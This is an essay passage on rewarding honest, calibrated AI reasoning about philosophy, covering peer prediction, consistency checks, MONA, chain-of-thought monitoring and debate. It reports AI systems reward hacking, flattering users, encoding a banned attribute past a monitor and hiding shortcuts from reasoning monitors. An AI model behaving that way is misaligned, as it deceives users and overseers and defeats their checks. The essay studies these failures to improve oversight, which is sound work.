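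Economists have worked for two decades on the related problem of how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser, proposed peer prediction, which pays a respondent according to how well her report predicts somebody else's. Suppose two readers separately check a draft about the pigs for a shift in the meaning of "harm". If one notices a shift, the other is more likely to have noticed one too. A reader who reports what she saw therefore helps predict the other's report, while one who answers at random does not.

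The original method requires whoever runs it to know what the respondents believed beforehand. Drazen Prelec removed that requirement in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share, and a second score rewards accurate predictions. For example, if 30% of philosophers call an argument sound and the group predicted 20%, those philosophers each score log(30/20), or about 0.41, for their answer. The other 70% call it unsound, against a predicted 80%, and each score about −0.13. The minority does better because its answer is more common than people expected.

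This method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds the argument sound will usually expect more people to agree with her than her opponents expect, so she should expect her real opinion to be more popular than the group predicts. Prelec proved that in a large group with shared background beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if the others are honest.

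Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the serum to train a model with 3 billion parameters. They asked it true-or-false questions in which the user had already stated an opinion, and sampled 64 responses to each, every one containing an answer and a prediction of how people would answer. They rewarded each response with its serum score, using the 64 responses as the group, and never told the model which answers were correct. Before training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the test questions. After training, it did so on 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

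For the philosopher, this is a promising way to reduce flattery, since it needs no verdict on the pigs, but the evidence is thin. The test had 100 questions, and the method clearly reduced sycophancy on them in only one of four other models. Mytsyk and colleagues also stress that the score concerns the model's own belief, which may be false. The score also can't distinguish a group that always reports its belief from one that always reports the opposite. If every response gives the same answer and perfectly predicts that the others will too, they all score zero and training stops changing the model, however bad the answer is.

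*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to longer answers. A small model predicts one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer it read is scored by how much the prediction improved. Qiu and colleagues used this score to train a model they had previously trained to deceive, and that model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters.

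Qiu and colleagues found that models' average scores tracked their accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so less accurate models tended to score higher. The researchers suspect that participants in the sciences share more background beliefs, which the theory relies on. If so, the method is poorly suited to philosophy, because philosophers who disagree about a question often also disagree about what would count as evidence.

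Peer scores are also open to collusion. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests, the method penalised a single deceptive participant among four but rewarded deception when two or three of the four were deceptive. Scores can be misleading even when nobody conspires. If two readers both find a draft more convincing because it is fluent, each one's honest approval predicts the other's, and both earn a good score whether or not the draft is sound. A new and sound objection that no other respondent has thought of may earn little, because it does not help to predict what they will say.

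Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether answers that are unexpectedly popular tend to be true. They asked five open models the same questions 25 times each and chose the answer that was more popular than the models had predicted. On a small set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the chosen answer was right 80% of the time. On the other sets, the method's signal was no better than chance. The models were also better at predicting one another than at finding the truth. They tended to agree even when asked to choose a letter after reading a string of random characters, a task with no right answer.

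*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports the opposite. On tests with known solutions, agreement between different models was the best guide for choosing among 12 candidate answers, which the paper credits to the models making different mistakes. Both results can be right, depending on how many mistakes the models share. Researchers can measure that by checking the answers, which they can't do in philosophy.

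### Checking whether probabilities fit together

Two probabilities can be inconsistent with each other even if nobody can say whether either is right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses this to grade forecasts before the events happen. One of its measures treats the forecasts as betting prices and looks for an arbitrage, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. If a model gives 70% to "pig experiments are wrong" and 50% to "pig experiments are not wrong", someone could sell it a bet on each that pays £1 if it wins, for £1.20 in total. Exactly one will pay out, so the model is certain to lose 20p.

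A similar check works on arguments. If a model gives one premise 90% and another 80%, and together they logically imply the conclusion, it must give the conclusion at least 70%, because the chance that at least one premise is false is at most 30%. A model that gives the conclusion 40% has to revise at least one of the three probabilities. The check also exposes long arguments that sound stronger than they are. Five independent premises at 90% each have only a 59% chance of all being true, so a draft that calls each premise "very likely" and the conclusion "almost certain" needs further support for that conclusion.

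There is some evidence that consistency goes with accuracy. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model became more consistent about events as far ahead as 2028, improving by 44% on the arbitrage measure. They also note that earlier work found a strong correlation between consistency and good forecasting. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, trained models to hold the same belief across different contexts, which made the models' knowledge of obscure facts less brittle by about 30%. The philosopher could similarly ask about the pigs before and after the example of the infant and see whether the probability changes. This kind of change in order affected Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers.

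A dogmatic model can easily pass the checks, though. A model that gives 100% to utilitarianism and everything that follows from it, and zero to everything else, is perfectly consistent, and so is one that does the same for Kant's ethics. A model trained only on consistency could also resolve a conflict the wrong way. If two premises imply an absurd conclusion, it may raise its probability for the conclusion when it should have doubted a premise. Someone also has to decide first which claims are logically related. If "harm" changes meaning between the premises, they don't imply the conclusion, and a check that overlooks this will push the model to accept the conclusion anyway.

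### Waiting for a considered verdict

The philosopher's verdict after a month is better than her verdict after an afternoon, so a developer could score the model against the later one. Suppose that after hearing the best objections, evaluators still accept 90% of true theses but only 30% of false ones. The model's best report for the thesis in the example then falls from 72% to 54%. That is closer to 40%, and the remaining gap comes from mistakes evaluators still make after reflection.

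The developer can keep the model from influencing the panel's conclusion by giving the panel only the thesis, not the model's essay or its stated probability. The model then can't raise its score by writing persuasively and can only try to predict what the panel will conclude. The developer should also choose the theses, because a model that chooses its own can score almost perfectly by putting 99% on claims such as "torturing people for fun is wrong".

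The main obstacle is the expert time required. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions, and a philosopher who spent one working day on each of 20,000 theses would need about 80 years. A panel could instead judge a small random sample, and the model would still do best to be honest about every thesis if it couldn't tell which ones the panel would pick. But a sample of 50 verdicts is too small to teach a model much, although it may be enough to reveal serious overconfidence. If the developer trained a reward model on those verdicts to generate more, the model being trained would learn to predict the reward model's verdicts, including its mistakes.

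Reflection can also fail if panellists spend the month discussing the question with chatbots, because they may end up with the opinions that chatbots tend to express, which a model would easily predict. Nor would longer reflection help with a bias that the whole profession shares. Still, I would trust this substitute most, because anything that improves the panel's judgment also improves the model's target.

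### What happens to doubt in practice

Most current incentives reward models for sounding sure. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, so on average it scores higher than one that says it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and deducting points for wrong answers accordingly. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 50% sure loses a point on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure gains 0.2.

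*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links this idea to scoring rules. If the model doesn't know which threshold will apply and its reward is averaged over all of them, it does best by stating its true chance of being right. With a suitable mix of thresholds, the average becomes the Brier reward.

Human raters, like benchmarks, can discourage models from expressing uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, found that raters were biased against uncertain answers in the human preference data that developers use for training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, by Jixuan Leng and colleagues, found that reward models favoured highly confident statements regardless of the answer's quality, much like the AI judges discussed earlier. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that models trained to reason at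 length tended to be overconfident and were worse calibrated on newer and harder tests.

Developers can evidently improve calibration, since Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 3 points with the Brier term in its reward and 37 without it. But none of its training questions was philosophical, and a model that readily expresses uncertainty about a date may still be overconfident about ethics.

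Rewarding doubt can discourage a model from trying to answer. When Chandak and colleagues used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, their model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, with almost zero confidence. If a model is 5% sure of its best guess, its expected reward for giving that guess is only 0.05², or 0.0025, so it has almost no incentive to think of one. Adding an extra point for a correct answer reduced these replies to about 4%. A philosophical model with a similar reward might learn that "this question remains deeply contested" is a safe answer to any question.

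Training on evaluators' approval could also teach a model to hedge, since many philosophers like modest prose. Its drafts may be full of "arguably" and "it might be thought", which make it seem careful. But readers learn nothing from these hedges if the model attaches them equally to its best and worst premises. The hedges can also make a bad argument harder to attack, because objecting to a claim that something "may" be wrong seems to miss the point.

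To test whether the hedges reflect the model's confidence, the philosopher could ask it for a probability for each premise in a fresh conversation, without showing it the draft. If it gives 90% to the premises it hedged and 50% to those it stated flatly, the hedging is only a style. If the numbers match the wording, she has learned that the model is consistent, but not that it is right. The numbers can also be a habit. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that training on stated confidence can use only the values that a model happens to produce. A model that almost always says 85% or 90% about ethics will rarely say 40%, so it will rarely be rewarded for doing so.

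### A probability with nothing to be right about

If there is no fact about whether pig experiments are wrong, the most natural meaning of "40% likely to be true" is a 40% chance that careful people would endorse the claim on reflection. The considered verdict is then a sample of what the model should predict, and the remaining mistakes come from people who haven't reflected enough or who aren't representative.

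But a figure of 60% could then describe two different situations. Careful people might all end up agreeing, and the model is 60% sure that they would accept the claim. Or they might remain divided forever, with 60% accepting it and 40% rejecting it. A score based on one randomly chosen panellist can't distinguish these situations, because the best report is 60% in both.

To distinguish a claim people would eventually agree about from one that would leave them divided, the developer could also ask the model for the probability that two people, chosen at random and reflecting separately, will both accept it. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability that one such person will accept the claim. If everyone would eventually agree, the probability for two is also 60%. If people would remain divided, it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The Brier score works for both questions, and a philosopher given both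 numbers would know whether to keep looking for a better argument or to expect that no argument will settle the matter.

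## Does judging the reasoning instead of the conclusion help?

Suppose the philosopher suspects that pig experiments are wrong. She approves 80% of the drafts that agree with her but only 50% of equally good drafts that disagree. A model trained on her approval will learn to agree with her, because agreeing raises its reward even if its arguments don't improve. If she graded only the reasoning, and applied the same standard whether or not she agreed with the conclusion, the model would gain nothing by guessing her opinion.

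Researchers use "process" for three different ideas. Step-level feedback grades each step of an argument separately. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, rewards each action for how sensible it looks in advance, so the model gets no reward for what the action leads to later. Process-focused evaluation, Carlsmith's term, means trusting a text because of what one knows about how it was written, and need not involve a reward.

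### Grading each step

Researchers first compared grading a model's reasoning steps with grading its final answer in mathematics, where they could check both. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on grade-school problems. Grading only the final answer produced about as many right answers as grading the steps, with less work for the graders. But some of the right answers came from faulty reasoning. The researchers cut the share of right answers with a mistake in the working from 14.0%, the best earlier result, to 3.4%. To get the reasoning right, they needed grades on the steps, or a reward model that reproduced such grades.

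Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested step-level grading on competition math problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual solution steps, trained a reward model on them, and used it to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The gap widened as the number of solutions grew, so the model trained on steps held up better under stronger selection.

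That is good news for someone choosing among many drafts, but Lightman and colleagues relied on knowing which answers were wrong. They had graders review solutions chosen specifically because the current reward model rated them highly and they ended in a wrong answer, since those were the most useful for training it. Nobody can assemble a similar collection of convincing essays about pigs that are known to be wrong.

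The graders could also tell whether a line of algebra was correct, and some steps in a philosophical essay can be checked in the same way. If a draft moves from "some experiments on pigs are cruel" to "experiments on pigs are cruel", a grader can mark the inference as invalid whatever she thinks of the conclusion. But an essay also needs premises, such as "a pig's pain matters as much as an equal human pain", and a utilitarian will probably grade that premise higher than a Kantian will. Step-level feedback stops the model from earning credit for a conclusion the grader likes, but it can still earn credit for premises she likes, and these may lead to the same conclusion.

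Splitting a hard judgment into small ones doesn't always make it easier. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even by dividing the work into many small tasks. A reader who doesn't know the literature on animal ethics may find each sentence of a draft reasonable and miss that the third premise is the one everybody disputes.

A developer also has to combine the grades for each step into one grade. Ten steps that are each 95% likely to be right have about a 60% chance of all being right if their errors are independent. If the errors aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities, which accounts for the way small chances of error add up over many steps. A developer could also use the average or the lowest grade, and each choice would train the model differently.

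| Draft | Average grade | Product of grades | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 95% | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| The same argument squeezed into two steps, each still graded 95% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Nine steps at 99% and one at 50% | 94% | 46% | 50% |
| The same, padded with ten truisms at 100% | 97% | 46% | 50% |

Training on the average grade of an argument's steps rewards padding, because adding truisms can raise an essay that depends on a premise as likely to be false as true above one with ten solid steps. Training on the product of the grades rewards leaps, because the model scores higher if it hides eight of its ten steps and the grader doesn't notice. Training on the lowest grade discourages padding but ignores the small doubts that accumulate over a long argument. I'd choose the product for an argument that needs all its steps, with a grader who marks down large leaps to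 remove much of the problem.

None of this catches a fallacy that arises only when steps are combined. The draft that shifts the meaning of "harm" may get a good grade both for its definition and for its later claim that harming the innocent is always wrong. An old philosophical exercise can expose the shift by replacing the word with its definition wherever it occurs and then grading the steps again. The later claim becomes "setting back the interests of the innocent is always wrong", and a grader who thinks of the vet and the sick dog will mark it down. An AI model could easily do this for every defined term in a draft. The exercise won't work for terms the draft never defines.

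### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. A philosophy rubric might include whether an essay defines its key terms, states its premises, draws only conclusions that follow from them, and answers an objection. A person or an AI model checks each criterion and adds up the points. A rubric need not mention the conclusion, so it is another way to grade the reasoning. Developers can also use rubric scores to train models in fields without an answer key.

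In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained a model this way on medical and scientific questions. It did better on a medical benchmark than a model rewarded with a single overall rating. The benchmark also used rubrics, written by doctors, so some of the gain may be skill at satisfying rubrics. Even so, doctors can base their criteria on what has happened to patients, while philosophers have only their views of what a good essay looks like.

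Training a model on a rubric gives it no incentive to do well on anything the rubric omits. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A model first wrote ten test cases for a program, and an AI judge graded each test for being valid and correct, but not for whether the tests covered the problem. The model then wrote the program and earned points for each test it passed. After ordinary RL, the model wrote tests that were correct but trivial, for example ones that all had the same right output. The program could pass these tests without solving the problem, and it did badly on a separate set of good tests.

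A philosophical rubric can be gamed in the same way. If an essay gets points for answering an objection, the easiest way to earn them is to answer a weak one. If it gets points for admitting uncertainty, a stock sentence at the end is enough. A developer can tighten the wording to "answers a serious objection," but the judge then has to know which objections are serious. As with the penalties on misleading strategies in the Old Bailey experiment, a criterion works best when the judge can check it from the text alone.

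The criteria can also be biased toward a conclusion. "Gives due weight to suffering" sounds like a rule of good reasoning, but it will favour drafts that condemn the experiments. One advantage of a rubric is that other people can read it. A Kantian can object to that line before anyone trains on it, whereas a philosopher's gut reaction to twenty drafts is hard to inspect. A rubric also makes grading more consistent, because a judge who has to answer six specific questions has less room to reward an essay for sounding authoritative.

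### Rewarding a step only for how it looks in advance

In the programming task, the model earned a reward for every test it wrote, so it already received feedback on its steps. It cheated anyway, because ordinary RL also credits an action for the rewards that come after it. An easy test earned points and also made the next task easier.

An essay written one paragraph at a time, with a grade after each, would have the same problem. Suppose a fair definition of harm earns 7 points and a slanted one earns 6, but the slanted one makes the final paragraph look stronger, so that paragraph earns 9 points instead of 5. Ordinary RL adds up the grades, so it encourages the slanted definition, which leads to a total of 15 points, over the fair one, which leads to 12.

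MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training is myopic, or short-sighted, because it compares actions only by their own rewards. The slanted definition gets 6 points and the fair one 7, so the model learns to write the fair one. But a model trained only for immediate results might never lay any groundwork. So an overseer also estimates from the action how useful it will be later, and adds this estimate to the reward. The model learns to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

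Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary RL in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. In the programming task, the model trained with MONA scored lower during training, but its programs did better on the held-out tests. The MONA model also tried the trick with easy tests, but training did not reinforce it.

In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, whereas cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary RL, the model almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant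 with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still encoded nationality instead of mentioning it, probably because it was already reluctant to mention it before training, so the monitor had less effect than it seemed to.

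The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. An agent trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box. It also did so when the overseer's foresight was imperfect, but when that foresight was very poor, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all.

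In a variation on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with an actual result. They ran a fixed copy of the model on the summary and graded the summary by the copy's decision, and the hidden signals came back. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action seems good without finding out what it led to. In philosophy, this means not grading by whether the reader ended up convinced. The Old Bailey prosecutors, for example, were rewarded for the juror's belief over the whole trial, so an early speech got credit for making a later one more effective.

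MONA is most useful to the philosopher if she discusses pigs with a chatbot for a month. Ordinary RL on her final verdict could teach the chatbot to praise her judgment in the first week so that she is more receptive in the fourth. MONA doesn't reward the early praise for its effect on her verdict, though an overseer who likes praise could still reward it at the time.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does nothing about cheating that takes a single step, such as sycophancy. If a model writes an essay and gets one grade, the essay is a single step, so MONA has nothing to change. Even with a grade for each paragraph, the last paragraph can exploit an ambiguity that got into the first by accident. Farquhar and colleagues also note that letting the agent explain why its action is a good idea can make single-step cheating more likely. Philosophy can't leave out the explanation, because the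 argument consists of it.

The MONA paper does not recommend the method for today's systems, because it gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. Its example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. The loss is probably smaller in philosophy, because AlphaGo could learn from winning and losing, while an essay's only result is whether somebody accepts it. But a philosophical argument can also look pointless until it is finished. Derek Parfit's pages on teletransporters might seem like a digression to an overseer who couldn't see what they would show about personal identity.

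### Can a grader ignore the conclusion?

Grading the reasoning is supposed to remove the reward for flattering the evaluator's opinion, but that works only if the grader ignores the conclusion. Deleting the last paragraph of a draft isn't enough, because most readers will guess the conclusion from two pages about what pigs can feel, much as the loan summaries revealed nationality without mentioning it.

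The philosopher could adapt Farquhar and colleagues' method of swapping the nationality by changing only a draft's announced verdict, from "wrong" to "permissible", and having one group of graders mark the opening premises under each version. If the marks for the same premises differ, the graders are responding to the verdict. This test needs no answer key, but it works only on premises that could belong to either essay, and it won't catch a grader who prefers premises that usually go with her side.

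A developer could instead ask for an essay on each side of every question and compare each essay only with others on the same side. Graders then couldn't favour an essay for its conclusion, because all the essays they compare would share it. In the example at the start of this section, the 30-point advantage for agreeing with the philosopher would disappear from the reward. The model would still be rewarded for whatever makes an essay look good to graders, whichever side it argues.

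One objection to ignoring the conclusion is that conclusions are evidence about the reasoning. If ten plausible steps lead to the claim that torturing people for fun is fine, a sensible reader decides that one of the steps is wrong, even if she can't say which. A grader who sees only the steps can't do this. Less is lost with a contested conclusion like the one about pigs, because the reader's confidence in the answer is itself in dispute. It seems best to grade the steps without the conclusion first, then have someone else look for consequences that almost nobody would accept. This way, a model would earn no credit for a popular conclusion but could lose credit for an absurd one.

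### When the grade reaches the model's private reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more like a philosopher's notes than her published argument, and grading it seems an obvious way to improve the model's reasoning. If the notes for a draft contain "this reader sounds like a utilitarian, so lead with suffering", a developer might want to penalise them.

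Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

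If the number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs of them did, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Under the penalty, the shortcuts the model mentioned, which a monitor could see, fell only from 89 to 80. Those it didn't mention, which a monitor couldn't see, roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. This is one small run, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute the change to anything other than the penalty.

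Some models may be especially good at this. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's models at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

Anthropic had an accident similar to Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models.

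OpenAI has reported a similar accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains why a test run afterwards may miss the damage. Suppose a model mentions a bad goal in one chain of thought in a thousand, and training teaches it to stop mentioning the goal. A general score for how readable the reasoning is will stay the same, because the rest of the reasoning hasn't changed. The review accepts that OpenAI's staff might well have noticed such mentions.

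Reading a model's reasoning without grading it can be very useful. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the chain of thought of a stronger model, o3-mini, while it worked on coding tasks. This could catch cheating far better than looking only at what the model did. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward at first made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much optimization they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

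Philosophers should therefore grade the essay but not the model's notes. If the notes show that the model chose its example to suit the reader, the philosopher has learned something she wouldn't have learned from the essay. She will keep learning such things only as long as the model isn't rewarded for clean notes. She can also select for clean notes by accident. If she asks for twenty drafts and keeps the one whose notes look most honest, she is selecting for notes that leave out any flattery as well as for drafts that are free of it.

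The damage would also be harder to detect than it was at Google, where researchers could compare what the model wrote about its shortcuts with the shortcuts visible in its solutions. But an essay that opens with a suffering pig looks the same whether the model chose the opening because it was relevant or because the reader would like it.

### Trusting an argument because of where it came from

The notes are one example of the evidence that process-focused evaluation relies on. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. He calls it output-focused evaluation when a reader works through the book's claims, and process-focused evaluation when the reader looks into the authors' reputation and the peer review. Most real judgments mix the two. Schwitzgebel's reason for giving extra weight to expert human authors is process-focused.

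Each of the two kinds of evidence can make up for what the other misses. Carlsmith imagines checking an employee's code. His checks might catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that the employee deliberately hid. If he also has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything, the checks are enough. Referees of philosophy papers look for honest mistakes and assume that the author was trying to get the question right, and this has mostly worked well.

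With an AI model, they would need some other basis for that assumption, and Carlsmith suggests two. Researchers can study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to harder ones. For example, they could train it on physics problems of difficulty one, test it at difficulty two, and use the result to estimate how well it will do at difficulty three, where they can't check the answers. They can also use transparency tools, which are meant to identify a model's aims from its internal workings. If such a tool could reliably show that a model was trying its hardest to write a sound argument, that would be strong evidence even for readers who couldn't follow the argument.

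Existing tools fall well short of that, and a sincere model can still be wrong about pigs. But this kind of evidence has an advantage over every sort of grading, because a developer who uses it only to decide whether to trust a model, and never to train or select one, puts no Goodhart pressure on it. That restriction is hard to keep in practice. A developer who tests ten models with a transparency tool and releases the one that looks most sincere has done best-of-10 selection on the tool's output.

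### Imitating good philosophers

A developer could also train a model without a score, on examples of good philosophy, so that it learns to write what a good philosopher would probably write next. Imitation copies the flaws in the examples but doesn't tend to make them more common. If one argument in a hundred contains an unnoticed shift in meaning, a model that imitates the examples accurately will make that mistake about as often. Best-of-n selection or RL could make it far more common.

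The examples are still selected to some extent, because referees approved the published papers and somebody has to decide who counts as a good philosopher. But these choices select from what people had already written, while RL keeps generating new text and searching it for whatever scores well.

Carlsmith's essay on human-like philosophy lists collecting and training on first-rate human examples as a clear baseline. He is more interested in people reasoning "in practice", when they have to extend a concept to a case in front of them, than in the theoretical arguments of most academic papers. For the pigs, this might mean records of a committee deliberating over whether to approve a particular experiment. Such records show people changing their minds, which papers usually leave out. There are probably far fewer of them than journal articles, and many are confidential.

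Elsewhere, Carlsmith describes a more ambitious version, in which a developer trains a model on enough of Bob's work that it reliably performs at Bob's level. If the developer could also trust the model to act like Bob where nobody could check the results, the checking problem would be much smaller. Carlsmith calls it a very open question whether this would work, since the training data would contain what Bob wrote but not what he thought. The GPT-3 model that imitated Daniel Dennett could often pass for him, but nobody tested whether it could work out a problem Dennett had never discussed.

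Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, is doubtful for a different reason. Its February 2026 post *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers how people could safely hand over large, hard-to-check projects to AI models. Redwood judges that, in many situations, models trained only on process feedback would be too much weaker than models trained on results to be competitive. It expects models trained purely by imitation to fall even further short. Redwood bases this judgment on how current models behave, and the post reports no experiment. Redwood does see a use for hybrids, in which a developer relies heavily on imitation, or uses process feedback in some parts of training and results in others.

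The objection has more force for Redwood's projects than for the philosopher's. Redwood is concerned with AI models that have to keep up with rivals while managing serious risks, and a slow, careful model might be useless for that. A philosopher who wants an honest essay about pigs loses little if another company's model could have written a cleverer one. But a developer of a general chatbot won't usually train a separate model for philosophy. The model that writes her essay will have had a lot of RL on coding and mathematics, and what it learned there about pleasing graders may carry over.

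Redwood also worries that training on behaviour, with any kind of grading discussed here, may be a bad way to get a model to try hard at philosophy, where people are confused and often disagree. The model might produce passable work but make much less progress than people would in the equivalent of 30 years of thinking. Redwood is somewhat hopeful because people also learn largely from feedback on their behaviour, and the best of them still do decent work on such questions.

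A developer could test an imitating model on work it can't have seen. Redwood suggests using unpublished research by MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, another organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, to see whether a model can reproduce or improve on it. Philosophers have many unpublished drafts that would serve the same purpose. A model could read a paper up to the point where the author met a difficulty, then try to find the author's eventual solution. Redwood warns that closeness to a human answer is a flawed measure, because the best answer may be a different one. A model that found a better solution would score low unless somebody read its answer and recognised that it was better.

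## Does asking for the strongest opposing case help?

A convincing essay against pig experiments is weaker evidence than the philosopher might think, because a capable model could probably have written a convincing essay defending them. Suppose a model asked to argue for a thesis convinces her 90% of the time if the thesis is true and 80% of the time if it is false. If her credence starts at 50%, being convinced should raise it only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

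She learns more if she also asks for the opposing case. When the thesis is true, the opposing essay argues for something false, so it fails to convince her 20% of the time. When the thesis is false, the opposing essay fails only 10% of the time. The table shows the possible results, assuming that the model tries equally hard on both sides and that one essay's success doesn't affect the other's.

| Which essays convince her | Chance if the thesis is true | Chance if it is false | Her credence afterwards |
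|---|---|---|---|
| Only the case for | 18% | 8% | 69% |
| Only the case against | 8% | 18% | 31% |
| Both | 72% | 72% | 50% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% | 50% |

Most of the time both essays convince the reader, and she should go back to 50% confidence. She gains little for twice the reading, but if she had read only the first essay, she would have believed its conclusion.

The second essay doesn't make her right more often. If she read only the case for the thesis, and bet on the thesis when it convinced her and against it when it didn't, she would win 55% of her bets. If she read both essays and tossed a coin whenever they tied, she would also win 55%, but she would know which bets were coin tosses.

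An evaluator can judge somewhat better by comparing the opposing essays than by passing or failing each one. If the same model wrote both, its fluency and confident tone raise her opinion of both by a similar amount, so that error cancels out when she compares them. The comparison doesn't remove errors caused by a trick that only one side can use.

Picking the best of several drafts makes a one-sided case even weaker evidence. If she asks for three essays in favour, and they succeed or fail independently, at least one will convince her 99.9% of the time when the thesis is true and 99.2% of the time when it is false. Finding a convincing one should raise her confidence in the thesis from 50% to 50.2%.

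### Debate and consultancy

In *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, Bricman contrasts two philosophical traditions. One judges an argument by whether it persuades its audience, the other by whether any opponent in a structured dialogue could undermine it. Training on approval follows the first tradition, and asking for the opposing case is a step towards the second. But as Bricman points out, we learn only so much about a claim from failing to refute it with limited effort. A search for counterexamples can cover every possibility in simple systems of logic, but not for an essay in ordinary English.

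In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed building this kind of opposition into training. In their method, called debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, and training rewards the one a judge picks as the winner. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, because the liar has to keep a whole story consistent while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it.

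They also had a mathematical reason for hope. Whether White can force a win from a chess position depends on more lines of play than anyone could read, but if two perfect players play it out, a spectator can learn the answer from the final board. Similarly, two debaters can narrow a huge disagreement down to one step that the judge can check. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theorem that, with optimal play, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that the judge gets the last step right. In a debate about pigs, that step may be whether a pig's pain matters as much as an equal human pain, and even perfect debaters could leave the philosopher as unsure about that as before.

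Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues one side to the judge. In most experiments, the AI has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described a judge that believed the lone advocate about 90% of the time. If such an advocate is wrong half the time, the judge can hardly do better than chance.

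### Early tests of debate

Akbir Khan and colleagues reported encouraging results in 2024 from debates in which the debaters could read a long passage and the judges couldn't. The judges had to choose between two answers to a question about the passage by following the debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, but in consultancy, more persuasion made them less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that judges agreed with a stronger consultant more often whether or not it was right.

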